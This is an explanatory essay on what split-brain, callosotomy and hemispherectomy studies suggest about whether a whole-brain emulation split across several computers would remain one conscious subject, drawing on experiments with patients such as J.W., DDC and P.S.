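# What split-brain and hemispherectomy patients show about the unity of consciousness in a divided brain emulation

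## The two hemispheres, the unity of consciousness and brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour and the internal workings behind that behaviour. Nobody has done this for a person. Such a model would almost certainly run on more than one machine, because a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and even today's much simplified models need thousands of computers. If one computer simulates the left half of the brain, another simulates the right half, and the two exchange messages over a cable, is there still one subject, meaning one being with a single first-person point of view to which all the experiences belong? Does the answer change if the cable is slow or someone unplugs it?

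No experiment can yet test whether consciousness would stay unified in a divided brain emulation, but medical cases are a partial substitute. A thick bundle of nerve fibres joins the brain's two hemispheres, and for more than eighty years surgeons have cut it in some patients with severe epilepsy. Other patients have lost a whole hemisphere, some people never develop the bundle, and a drug can silence one hemisphere for a few minutes. How far these cases bear on a divided emulation depends on what "one subject" means, what each procedure leaves connected, and whether a computer model can be conscious.

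### What "one subject" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) opens with a woman called Mary waiting in her car at a red light while a long line of protesters crosses the road. She runs her fingers round the steering wheel and likes its warmth. "Goodnight Irene" is playing on the radio, and she thinks it is a good day.

All of these experiences belong to Mary. Philosophers call this subject unity, meaning that every experience a system produces belongs to one subject. In *Split-Brain*, a joint review by leading researchers on split-brain patients, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) treat a system as having subject unity if it contains one first-person perspective rather than several.

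Mary can also use what she sees and what she hears together. She can tell a passenger that the marchers are still crossing and that an old song is on, or turn the song down to hear the chanting. This is access unity. According to *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003), two mental states with the contents P and Q are access-unified when the conjunction "P and Q" is available for verbal report, for reasoning and for the deliberate control of behaviour. The conjunction only has to be available, so Mary need not mention the song.

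Phenomenal unity concerns how things feel. Two experiences are phenomenally unified when a subject has them together as parts of a single overall experience. For example, there is something it is like for Mary to see the marchers and something it is like for her to hear the song, but there is also something it is like for her to see the marchers while hearing the song.

These kinds of unity ordinarily go together, so it takes an unusual case to separate them. Bayne and Chalmers use a memory experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed a grid of letters, three rows of four, for 250 milliseconds. A tone then indicated which row to report, and on average subjects got 3.3 of its four letters right, whichever row it was. When they had to report the whole grid, they got only 4.5 of the twelve letters. So they could access any one row, but not all three together.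 Yet there is little reason to think the grid looked to them like three disconnected scenes. Bayne and Chalmers conclude that a failure of access unity does not by itself show a failure of phenomenal unity, though they grant that other readings are possible (reporting some letters may destroy access to the rest).

It is less clear how much this helps with a divided brain. Sperling's subjects each had one reporting system with limited capacity, which could access any row. A divided brain or emulation may contain two systems, each holding information that the other cannot access.

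Access unity without phenomenal unity is also at least conceivable. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that functions exactly like a normal person but has no experiences. A zombie copy of Mary could report the marchers and the song together, so it would have access unity, but it would have no experiences to be unified.

Philosophers dispute whether one subject can have experiences that are not felt together. Bayne and Chalmers defend the view that this is impossible, though they say they are not certain. If they are right, a brain that produces two sets of experiences which nobody feels together must contain two subjects. The philosopher Susan Hurley took seriously another possibility, called partial unity. Mary might feel the warmth of the wheel together with the sight of the marchers, and also together with the sound of the song, without the sight and the sound being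 felt together. Nobody can imagine what that would be like. Hurley answered that there need be nothing it is like to be in such a state as a whole, so our failure to imagine it proves little. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that partial unity is incoherent.

*On Bayne and Chalmers’ Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) objects instead that the thesis leaves the word "subject" undefined and that every plausible definition makes the thesis trivially true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayne later proposed that a subject is an animal of some sort. Under that definition, a patient is clearly one subject, because they remain one human being whatever the state of their brain. The definition can't tell us how many subjects an emulation contains, because an emulation is not an animal and has no bodily boundary to mark where one subject ends. Counting first-person perspectives, as de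 Haan and colleagues do, is harder but makes sense for both patients and emulations.

### The hemispheres and their connections

Each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side of the world. When the eyes rest on a point, information about everything to its left goes to the right hemisphere, and everything to its right to the left hemisphere. This is true whichever eye is open, because each eye sends fibres to both hemispheres. Touch follows a similar pattern, so the left hemisphere receives most of what the right hand feels.

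The left hemisphere also controls the right hand, and the right hemisphere the left hand. This division is fairly strict for the fingers, but both hemispheres have some control over the upper arm. De Haan and colleagues consider it unsettled how much one hemisphere alone can do with the arm and hand on the same side of the body. A reaching movement of the left arm is therefore weaker evidence about the right hemisphere than a fine movement of the left fingers.

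Speech usually comes from the left hemisphere, with some variation between people that may be related to handedness. Experimenters can show a word or picture to one hemisphere by placing it on one side of the point of gaze. They can then try to get an answer from one hemisphere by asking for speech or for a movement of one hand.

The main link between the two hemispheres is the corpus callosum, which anatomists usually credit with about 200 million fibres. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, arrived at roughly 260 million. They multiplied the density of fibres under the microscope, about 370,000 per square millimetre, by the average cross-section of the callosum in scans of 1,065 people, about 690 square millimetres. Another team's method of tracing fibres in the scans gave 110 million, so the usual figure is probably right to within a factor of two.

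The fibres of the corpus callosum are thinly spread. Rosen and Halgren divided the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, into 360 areas. The median link between areas in opposite hemispheres had about 1,300 fibres, compared with about 6,200 for areas in the same hemisphere. They estimated that the cortex has about 11.5 billion pyramidal cells, the neurons that supply its long-range fibres. If each callosal fibre comes from its own cell, only about one pyramidal cell in 44 sends a fibre across. Most of the fibres join matching areas in the two hemispheres, and they cross roughly in order from front to back. The front part of the callosum joins the prefrontal areas, and the rearmost part, the splenium, carries most of the visual signals, so the effects of a partial cut depend on where the surgeon makes it.

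Several smaller bundles of fibres, called commissures, also cross the midline. *Redundancy circuits of the commissural pathways in human and rhesus macaque brains* gives the anterior commissure 3.5 million fibres, less than a fiftieth of the number in the corpus callosum. *An atlas of white matter anatomy, its variability, and reproducibility* reports that the larger division of the anterior commissure connects the temporal lobes, the occipital lobes and above all the two amygdalae, which are involved in emotion. Other commissures join the left and right hippocampus, which is important for memory, but *Multimodal anatomy of the human forniceal commissure* describes these connections as disproportionately reduced in primates. A callosotomy cuts only the corpus callosum, while a commissurotomy also cuts the smaller bundles, and some patients have had operations between the two.

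None of these operations separates the two sides completely. Both hemispheres stay attached to the thalamus, a paired structure beneath the cortex that relays most sensory signals, and to the brainstem, which keeps the whole brain awake and the body breathing. De Haan and colleagues highlight the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends its output to both. A surgeon has to leave the brainstem alone, but the designer of a divided emulation could cut the model straight down the middle, which would sever connections that every split-brain patient keeps.

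### How separate the hemispheres are before any surgery

Even an intact brain does much of its work separately in each hemisphere. *Cognitive independence and interactions between cerebral hemispheres* (Brincat and Miller, 2025) reviews the evidence from people and monkeys. People can hold only a few items in visual working memory, but they do much better when the items are spread across both sides of the visual field than when they all lie on one side. When the store for one side is full, the other still has room.

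Attention to places is similarly independent in the two hemispheres. Cohen and Maunsell recorded from visual area V4 in both hemispheres of monkeys at once, and estimated on each trial how closely the activity on each side matched the ideal pattern for attending to the correct place. The estimates predicted how well the animal would perform, but the left and right estimates did not vary together. The two sides did vary together when the animals had to attend to a feature such as orientation.

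The hemispheres share more information as processing moves towards action. In a task that John Duncan's group gave to monkeys, an object's identity at first registered mainly in the prefrontal cortex on the opposite side from the object. A few hundred milliseconds later, the prefrontal cortex on both sides carried a signal for whether the object was the target. The motor cortex of each hemisphere carries signals for both arms at nearly equal strength. When a person tracks an object that crosses the midline, the receiving hemisphere starts preparing for it before it crosses. Brincat and Miller compare this to modern mobile phone networks, which connect a moving caller to the next tower before disconnecting them from the previous one.

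All of this evidence consists of test scores and neural activity, which do not measure experience directly. The independence is also only partial, since people remember two items on opposite sides slightly less well than one. Still, people with intact brains do not report two visual worlds. If someone with partly separate memory and attention can be one subject, then finding separate memory and attention in an emulation would not be enough to show that it contains two.

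### What an emulation is, and how far the work has come

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target given the same inputs. An emulation does this by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but it will probably produce a made-up answer when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

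To build a brain emulation, researchers need a map of the wiring (a connectome), recordings that show how the neurons behave, and a computer that can run the result. The maps are complete only for small animals. Researchers have mapped about ten nervous systems of the worm *C. elegans*. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has about 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. In the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues list is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked the tracing of 104 of the roughly 16,000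 cells identified in it.

Recording lags further behind. According to the same report, as of 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each one. Larval zebrafish came closest, at around 80 per cent.

Some models of the fly brain now use its real wiring. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes one that covers the whole brain, with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit with a single voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up, it drains away over time, and the neuron spikes when the voltage reaches a threshold. In November 2026, a group at the Janelia research campus in the United States presented a model that connects the fly's wiring map to a virtual body, including all 96 leg muscles. 许 (2026) reported in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that when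 the researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn, some of its descending neurons showed activity patterns like those in living flies.

Comparisons with recorded activity matter because lifelike movement alone is weak evidence. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the wiring map of a worm to the body of a fly and training an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, even though it was biologically meaningless.

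Computers can already run models the size of a human brain, but the data needed to emulate a particular one is far behind. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen using 18,432 nodes, each in effect a separate computer. The year before, another team ran a model of a mouse cortex with 9 million more detailed neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Shenzhen model is the size of a human brain, but it does not emulate any particular person's brain. Its neurons are integrate-and-fire units, its synapses do not change with experience, and its wiring follows statistics from brain scans, with the strength and delay of each connection drawn at random. To save memory, the software can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random seed when the neuron fires, which is possible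 only because the synapses were not copied from a particular brain.

Stanford researchers instead plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The article also mentions open questions about the plan's feasibility and usefulness. Such a model would count as a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense unless its internal workings also matched the brain's.

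The Shenzhen run matters for the question of unity mainly because of how its model was divided among machines. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes just to fit in memory, and its neurons communicate across nodes through a great many small messages, averaging 357 bytes. A faithful emulation would have to store a real person's synapses and more biological detail, so it would probably need even more memory. An emulated human brain would then normally be divided among machines, and much of the signalling that crosses the corpus callosum in a biological brain would cross a computer network.

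### The assumption that connects patients to emulations

Nobody doubts that a split-brain patient who is awake and talking is conscious, but people disagree about how many subjects there are. With an emulation, it is an open question whether there is any subject at all. Applying findings from patients to emulations therefore requires the substrate assumption, which is that a simulation with the same causal organization as a conscious brain is itself conscious. Causal organization is the pattern of which parts affect which others, and how, regardless of what the parts are made of.

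It is not true by definition that a system that functions like a conscious being is conscious. If a zombie is even conceivable, these are different ideas, and the claim that they go together needs support. Integrated information theory, which locates consciousness in the physical interactions inside the hardware, rejects that claim for ordinary digital computers. Zanichelli and colleagues do not discuss consciousness in their report.

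The assumption is also vague about the level of detail at which the organization has to match. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological features a faithful emulation needs. Their candidates include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond. If one of these matters for experience, the assumption doesn't cover a model that omits it, even if the model speaks fluently.

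Part of the evidence carries over to an emulation even if the assumption is false. Access unity concerns which information can reach speech, reasoning and action, and a faithful emulation reproduces those causal routes. If a patient cannot name an object after surgeons cut certain fibres, an accurate emulation of the same brain should fail in the same way when the corresponding messages stop, whether or not it has experiences. The evidence about phenomenal unity and subject unity carries over only if the emulation does have experiences. In that case, the same cut should leave as many subjects in the emulation as the operation leaves in the patient, but the assumption does not settle whether that number is one or two.

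Some of the human and computational cases remove fibres from a whole, connected brain, some remove tissue, and others affect the timing of signals or the input from outside. No operation in the table slows the signals between the hemispheres but leaves them otherwise intact, so the nearest human comparison for slow links is the ordinary delay of signals along nerve fibres.

| Case | What it removes |
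|---|---|
| Complete callosotomy | Fibres: the whole corpus callosum (a commissurotomy also removes smaller commissures) |
| Partial callosotomy | Fibres: one part of the corpus callosum |
| Callosal agenesis | Fibres: all or part of the corpus callosum, which never formed |
| Wada test, an injection of anaesthetic into one carotid artery | Working tissue: most of one hemisphere, for a few minutes |
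| Hemispherectomy | Tissue: one hemisphere, permanently |
| Hemispherotomy | Input and output: nearly all neural connections of one hemisphere, which stays alive in the skull |
| Emulation reduced to one hemisphere | The simulated equivalent of tissue |
| Emulation on several machines with fast links | Nothing, as long as every message arrives on time |
| Emulation on several machines with slow links | Time: messages take longer to arrive |
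| Network partition, in which machines keep running but cannot exchange messages | The simulated equivalent of fibres, until the network recovers |

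## Complete callosotomy: what patients can and cannot do

Surgeons cut the corpus callosum in people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs, to keep seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. *One Brain. Two Minds?* (Rosen, 2018) dates the first group of operations to 1939, in Rochester, New York. A. J. Akelaitis examined those patients at length and found them much the same as before surgery. For about two decades, many researchers accepted that cutting the callosum's roughly 200 million fibres had hardly any effect on the mind.

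The psychologist William McDougall thought that the mind was separate from the brain, and that his own would stay whole if his brain were divided. According to Corballis (2010), he asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever became incurably ill, but nobody carried out the request.

In cats and monkeys, by contrast, the same cut reliably stopped the hemispheres from sharing certain kinds of information. *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man* (Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry, 1962) then described early tests of a 48-year-old war veteran whose corpus callosum, anterior commissure and hippocampal commissure had been cut. His results tended to agree with those from animals and not with Akelaitis's. The main advance was a testing method that gave information to one hemisphere at a time.

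### One trial, step by step

A patient known as Joe, or J.W. in most papers, took part in a well-known demonstration. In such tests, the patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen while the experimenter checks that his eyes are still. A word then appears well to the left of the dot, typically for 120 to 150 milliseconds. People generally need longer than that to move their eyes to a new target, so the word disappears before he can look straight at it, and only his right hemisphere receives it.

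Joe's right hemisphere received the word "Texas". In an intact brain, the information would cross the corpus callosum to the left hemisphere, which usually produces speech, but surgeons had cut Joe's corpus callosum. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, drew a cowboy hat. According to de Haan and colleagues, his spoken comments showed no insight into why his hand had drawn it.

A trial like this proves little without comparison trials. If the same word appears on the right, the patient can read it aloud, so he can read and speak. The left hand's drawing shows that the right hemisphere received the word and understood something about it. Patients succeed when one hemisphere can do the whole task and fail when information has to cross between hemispheres, as when the right receives a word and the left must say it. Researchers call this pattern the disconnection syndrome.

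### The classic findings

Roger Sperry, his student Michael Gazzaniga and the surgeon Joseph Bogen found the same pattern in touch. Blindfolded patients could name an object held in their right hand but not one held in their left, though they could still pick out the correct object from a collection with their left hand. With pictures, patients often said they had seen nothing on the left and then pointed to the correct item with their left hand.

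The patients also could not compare things across the midline. In *The disconnection syndrome*, Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga (1994) showed patients two digits for about 150 milliseconds and asked whether they were the same. When both digits were on one side, J.W. scored between 87 and 99 per cent, depending on the side and the hand he used. With one digit on each side, he scored 47.6 per cent with the right hand and 53.6 per cent with the left, over 576 trials with each hand, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A second patient, V.P., also fell from nearly perfect scores to chance.

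A third patient, D.R., shows why the one-sided trials matter. She too was at chance across the midline, but she was also at chance when both digits were on the left. Her right hemisphere may have been unable to do the task, so her failure across the midline isn't evidence about the connection between her hemispheres.

Patients can also score above chance on a comparison task without combining information from the two hemispheres. The psychologist Justine Sergent had reported that some patients could tell which of two digits was larger, even when each hemisphere saw only one. Seymour and colleagues pointed out that a hemisphere could get 78 per cent right in her design using only its own digit. It would guess that its own digit was larger if that digit was 6 or more, that the other was larger if its own was 4 or less, and guess at random only on a 5. J.W. scored 73 and 78 per cent with his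 two hands on that version. When the researchers removed the shortcut, he scored 49 and 56 per cent, which was no better than chance.

Separating the hemispheres even helps with some tasks. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which people searched for a target among other items. Split-brain patients found it about twice as fast when the items were spread over both visual fields as when they were all in one. People with intact brains got no such benefit. In another experiment, patients could remember two sequences of patterns at once, one in each field, while the controls could not. Some separation between the hemispheres is normal, as the evidence from intact brains showed, but in these two experiments the patients' hemispheres worked more independently than the controls' did.

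### What stays joined

Outside the laboratory, the patients are hard to tell from anyone else, which Bogen called their "social ordinariness". Apart from some odd incidents soon after surgery, they behave normally in company and report feeling unchanged. But De Haan and colleagues say that nobody has systematically observed their daily behaviour in much detail. Daily life is also a poor test of the connection between the hemispheres, because patients can move their eyes and head, which soon lets both hemispheres see everything.

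The laboratory evidence for remaining unity is stronger. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the dispute, agree that patients can report the presence and location of a stimulus anywhere in the visual field, in words or with either hand. This has held for every patient and every kind of stimulus tested so far. Patients in the early studies who said they had seen "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw.

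Information about some visual features also passes between the hemispheres. If one slanted line appears on each side of the midline, patients can judge accurately whether the two would join up or run parallel. If a dot appears on one side and then another appears 2 to 14 degrees away on the other, they can tell whether the timing gives an impression of movement. But most cannot say whether two shapes on opposite sides match.

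In a 1994 experiment, Eran Zaidel and Zohar Eviatar found that patients could identify a letter in either visual field with either hand, for example an A on the left with the right hand. But most of the time they could not compare the same letters across the two fields. So some information about a letter's identity seems to reach the system that chooses the response, but not in a form that allows a direct comparison.

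### Two ways round the cut

The first neural explanation is that information crosses below the cortex. A second visual route, besides the main one to the back of the brain, runs through the superior colliculus in the midbrain and the pulvinar in the thalamus to the parietal lobes. The left and right colliculi have their own connecting bundle, which callosotomy leaves intact. According to Rosen, Michael Corballis and others proposed this route in 2018, building on work with monkeys and patients from the late 1960s and early 1970s.

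Brain scans show that some signals reach both sides. In patients with a cut callosum, painful stimulation of one hand activates an area for bodily sensation in both hemispheres. In one patient who had lost all the major commissures, activity in at least two pairs of matching left and right regions still rose and fell together about as closely as in healthy people. These scans don't show what information crosses, though. The midbrain route is a good candidate for carrying where something is and whether it moved, but a less obvious one for carrying what it is.

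The second explanation is that a hemisphere can sometimes move the hand on its own side, so no information needs to cross between the hemispheres. If the right hemisphere sees a dot on the left and guides the right arm towards it, information seems to have crossed when it hasn't.

J.W.'s drawings show how easily this can fool an observer. Experimenters showed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. They then tried "hot" and "dog". His left hand drew a fire, which matched the word in his right hemisphere, and then a dog on top of it, which matched the word in his left, but never the food. Volz and colleagues conclude that the hemispheres had taken turns controlling the hand.

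Same-side control is more plausible for pointing than for fine finger movements, and it cannot explain how a patient describes something that only the right hemisphere saw. For speech, the information has to reach the left hemisphere, either through the spared fibres or by cross-cuing, in which information passes from one hemisphere to the other through movements or other signals outside the cut connections.

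### The 2017 challenge to the textbook account

The classic account predicts that the left hand will respond well to stimuli on the left and badly to stimuli on the right, while the right hand and speech will show the reverse. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of where the stimulus appears depends on how the patient responds. *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017) states that earlier work had described this pattern but never measured its strength.

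In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) set out to measure it in two patients, DDC and DDV. Both had the operation as young adults, at least ten years earlier, and scans confirmed that the cut was complete. An eye-tracker checked that they were looking at the centre when each stimulus appeared.

In the first of five experiments, both patients reported whether a stimulus had appeared and where, answering with the left hand, with the right hand and in words. Detection was nearly perfect and localization was well above chance. Contrary to the prediction, neither depended on whether the responding hand was on the same side as the stimulus.

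As Rosen notes, only one of the two patients, DDC, did the follow-up experiments, so the evidence about identifying objects is limited. He could compare two stimuli within one visual field but not across the midline, which replicated the classic finding. He was better at matching a picture to a sample when the picture was on the left, and much better at matching it to a verbal label when it was on the right. This suggests that each hemisphere was processing its own half of the scene with its own strengths. Yet the way he answered still made no difference. He was better at matching pictures on the left even when he answered with his right hand or in words.

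Pinto's team also asked whether DDC was aware of what he was reporting. People with some kinds of brain damage can guess correctly about things they say they cannot see, so correct answers alone would not show awareness. DDC therefore rated his confidence after each answer. He was more confident when he was right, and even on high-confidence trials his accuracy did not depend on the type of response. The ratings are good evidence that the system giving the answer had access to the information and could judge its reliability. They are weaker evidence about whether a single subject saw both sides, because a confidence rating is itself another response.

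The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, quotes the paper's report that both patients said they saw the whole visual field, felt and controlled their whole body, and had noticed no other conscious agent since the operation. Neuroskeptic advises some caution about these reports, because if the right hemisphere contained a second subject that could not speak, the speaking one might well fail to notice it.

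Pinto's team concluded that the operation leaves one conscious perceiver, who receives two streams of visual information that never merge. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film with the sound out of step with the picture. They also give a rival reading, in which two subjects coordinate what they do, and the patients' behaviour fits either reading.

In a University of Amsterdam press release, Pinto estimated that the hemispheres exchange perhaps one bit per second, though this is a rough guess, not a measurement. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a dot has appeared, but picking one picture out of eight takes three bits. The release also quotes him as calling the hemispheres "completely insulated from each other", which is too strong because the surgery spares connections below the cortex.

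Volz and colleagues accept the location results but not the conclusion. They argue that information about location could cross through the midbrain, and that either hemisphere may be able to point with either hand. The second possibility would also explain why Pinto's team found no significant delay when a patient responded to a coloured circle with the "wrong" hand, since the hemisphere that saw the circle would be moving that hand itself.

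The published accounts also disagree about the facts. Volz and colleagues describe the patient as able to report where a stimulus was, but not what it was, when the answer had to come from the hemisphere that had not seen it. According to the summary of the 2017 paper, identity was recognized above chance with every type of response. Pinto, Volz, Hillyard and others repeat in a later joint review that DDC's performance depended heavily on the visual field but not on the type of response. If that is right, some information about identity does cross between the hemispheres, though DDC still did much worse on some tasks when the picture was on the side less suited to the task.

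Reaction times might have shown how information crosses between the hemispheres, since a slower answer from the other hemisphere would suggest an indirect route. Volz and colleagues criticize Pinto's team for not reporting reaction times for the naming and matching experiments.

### Confident and wrong

DDC returned for a study of why he could report on each side but not compare the two. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) showed him two shapes at once for 120 milliseconds. Each was a square, a circle or a triangle, and the two appeared either on the same side of the central dot or on opposite sides. In each of 144 trials, he said whether the shapes were the same and rated his confidence from one to three.

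DDC did better than chance when the shapes were on the same side, and he was more accurate when he felt more confident. He was guessing when they were on opposite sides, and his accuracy did not vary with his confidence. Yet he gave the highest confidence level on 52 per cent of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21 per cent of the same-side trials. He also said the task was much easier with the shapes on opposite sides of the dot. People with intact brains generally find that arrangement easier too, because both shapes are closer to the centre of vision. DDC seems to have had the usual feeling of ease without the ability that normally goes with it.

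If interviewed, an emulation of DDC's brain would presumably insist that its vision was whole. The report would be sincere if the emulation had experiences at all, but it would not show that the two halves were exchanging the information needed to compare shapes. Checking a divided emulation for that exchange would require a lateralized test.

In the second experiment, DDC saw the stimuli one at a time. A square or a circle appeared on one side, and after a pause, a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the other. He had to answer "X" if it was an X and recall the first shape if it was a question mark. He was right on 80.8 per cent of the trials that used both sides and 74.2 per cent of those that used only one. On the question-mark trials alone, the scores were 68.7 and 58.7 per cent.

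Pinto and colleagues explain this with two routes. In a healthy brain, the splenium merges the two halves of the scene quickly and automatically. Surgery destroyed that route in DDC, but a slower, deliberate route remains, which may carry something more abstract than an image, such as the idea of a circle or the word for it. They suggest that he does not use this slower route when comparing two shapes at once, because he already believes he can see the answer.

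The second experiment supports this less firmly than Pinto and colleagues suggest when they call his recall almost perfect. Someone who knows that a question mark calls for a square or a circle will be right half the time by guessing, so 68.7 per cent is only modestly better than chance, and 58.7 per cent on at most 48 trials could easily be luck. The one-sided trials are also an awkward comparison. DDC answered in words, so when both stimuli were on the left, the answer still had to get from his right hemisphere to his speech.

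DDC also only has to know which of two shapes came first and which of two instructions followed, without comparing two images. A very narrow channel between the hemispheres could carry that information. The result is therefore better evidence of a limited exchange between the hemispheres than of unity in all of DDC's conscious processing. Pinto and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out complex cross-cuing, though they think it unlikely because patients have not mentioned using it.

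### The German patients and the conflict

A new group of patients, who had their operations in Bielefeld, Germany, in recent years, has made the 2017 result harder to generalize. At a March 2026 symposium, described in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reported that the patients with complete cuts had a clear disconnection syndrome on bedside tests. Some of them also did a computerized version of the Pinto task with eye-tracking. Miller found no indication of unified control across the hemispheres. At the same session, Edward de Haan restated the case for one conscious agent, based on the Italian patients.

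The published summary of Miller's talk does not give scores or the number of patients who did the computerized task, so it is hard to judge how large the difference was. Still, the format of the answers would not explain why two groups get different results on essentially the same task. Pinto's team made patients choose between fixed answers, while early studies often relied on what patients said or drew, and that change alone might have revealed abilities that the older tests missed.

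An incomplete cut has explained surprising results before. L.B., one of the Californian patients Bogen and Philip Vogel operated on, could consistently compare items across the midline and could often name things on his left after a delay. Much of the evidence for "reunified" split brains came from him and one other patient, N.G. Seymour and colleagues noted that two of L.B.'s three scans after surgery showed a small patch of material around the splenium, and only the latest showed a complete cut. They considered him unrepresentative in any case. V.P. also had some spared fibres, and she scored about 60 per cent in one of her three tests across the midline.

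This explanation works less well for DDC. Scans confirmed that his cut was complete, and he still fails to compare shapes, which L.B. could do. The other commissures do not help explain his unified control either. DDC lost most of his anterior commissure along with his corpus callosum. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the German patients with complete cuts, all of whom kept their anterior, posterior and hippocampal commissures. If those bundles produced unified control, the German patients should have more of it than DDC.

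Patients may also differ in how their brains were organized before surgery. De Haan and colleagues suggest that handedness could matter, because it is related to how much language the right hemisphere has. A right hemisphere with more language could follow instructions better and perhaps send more useful information to the left. All three German patients in the 2025 paper are right-handed, and tests before surgery placed their language in the left hemisphere.

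The clearest difference is the time since surgery. DDC and DDV had lived with divided brains for at least a decade, while Bekir and colleagues tested their three patients with complete cuts 34, 26 and 6 months after surgery. Two of these three had the operation at 49 and 57, so their brains may also have been less able to adapt than those of people who had it as young adults. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*, raised the possibility that the split mind is real but temporary. Pinto's team had itself said that patients might develop new mechanisms, or even new connections, over the years.

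Patients do not recover every ability with time. J.W. was still at chance in comparing digits about 13 years after his operation, and DDC cannot compare shapes. Over the years, patients may get better at using the limited routes that remain, such as the midbrain, same-side control and cross-cuing. Testing the German patients on the same task every few years would show whether they come to respond as DDC does.

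If they do, the length of a disconnection would also matter for an emulation. An emulation could learn to use its remaining routes only if its simulated synapses could change and it had enough simulated time. After a network failure lasting one simulated minute, a patient who had just had surgery would be a better comparison than DDC after a decade of practice.

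## Whether the mute right hemisphere is a conscious subject

*Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* (Lövgren, 2025) describes an experiment by Roger Sperry that philosophers often use when discussing split-brain patients. The word "key" appears on the left of the screen and "ring" on the right. The patient says she saw "ring" and denies seeing another word. When she has to find the matching object with her left hand, which she cannot see, she picks out a key, although a ring and a keyring are also there. She then says she is holding a ring.

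Nobody in this debate doubts that someone consciously saw "ring". The dispute is about "key", which the patient's right hemisphere received and used to find a key by touch. This may have happened without any experience. If there was an experience, it may have belonged to the subject who saw "ring" or to a second subject.

### Evidence that the right hemisphere has experiences

Split-brain patients cannot name pictures shown in their left visual field, but according to Volz and colleagues, they can match these pictures to written or spoken words and to related objects, and remember them for comparison with a later picture. The researchers find it hard to believe that such advanced processing could happen without consciousness. How convincing this argument is depends on how much a brain can do unconsciously.

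Sperry, Zaidel and Zaidel (1979), in *Self recognition and social awareness in the deconnected minor hemisphere*, tested the right hemisphere's awareness of self and society in two patients. The patients wore a contact lens with a small screen that blocked half of the visual field, so one hemisphere could look at length over a set of four to nine pictures. Among neutral, unfamiliar pictures, the experimenters placed ones of the patient, relatives, pets and belongings, as well as entertainers and political, historical and religious figures. The patients' choices and emotional reactions suggested that the right hemisphere's awareness was roughly comparable to the left's. However, the emotional reactions can't be attributed to the right hemisphere alone, because the surgery leaves some of the brain's emotional systems joined below the cortex.

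The most striking answers came from a boy known as P.S., whose surgeon had cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976. His right hemisphere could not speak, but it could spell and understand a lot of language. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (*A Divided Mind*, 1977) asked him questions aloud, replacing the key words with "blank", and then flashed the missing words on the left. For example, he heard "Who blank?" and his right hemisphere received "are you?". He answered by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand.

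P.S. spelled "Paul" for his name and "Liz" for his favourite girl. He gave "Sunday" for the next day and "good" for his mood. He spelled "automobile race" for the job he would pick, although he often said aloud that he would be a draftsman. He could not name the words shown on the left, so his left hemisphere apparently did not know the full questions.

The researchers also flashed words to one hemisphere at a time and had P.S. point to a number showing how good or bad he felt about each. The right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's. In a similar test about a month later, the ratings matched for 12 of 16 words. P.S. was difficult to manage on the day of the first test and calm on the day of the second, but two sessions are too few to show a connection.

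Donald MacKay had argued that a split brain should not count as a split mind until each half proved to have its own system for valuing things and setting goals. P.S.'s results come close to meeting that standard, but he is an unusual case. His seizures began at about age two, with a focus in the left temporal lobe, which may have led his right hemisphere to take on more language than usual. LeDoux and colleagues warn that what his case shows to be possible in a right hemisphere need not be normal.

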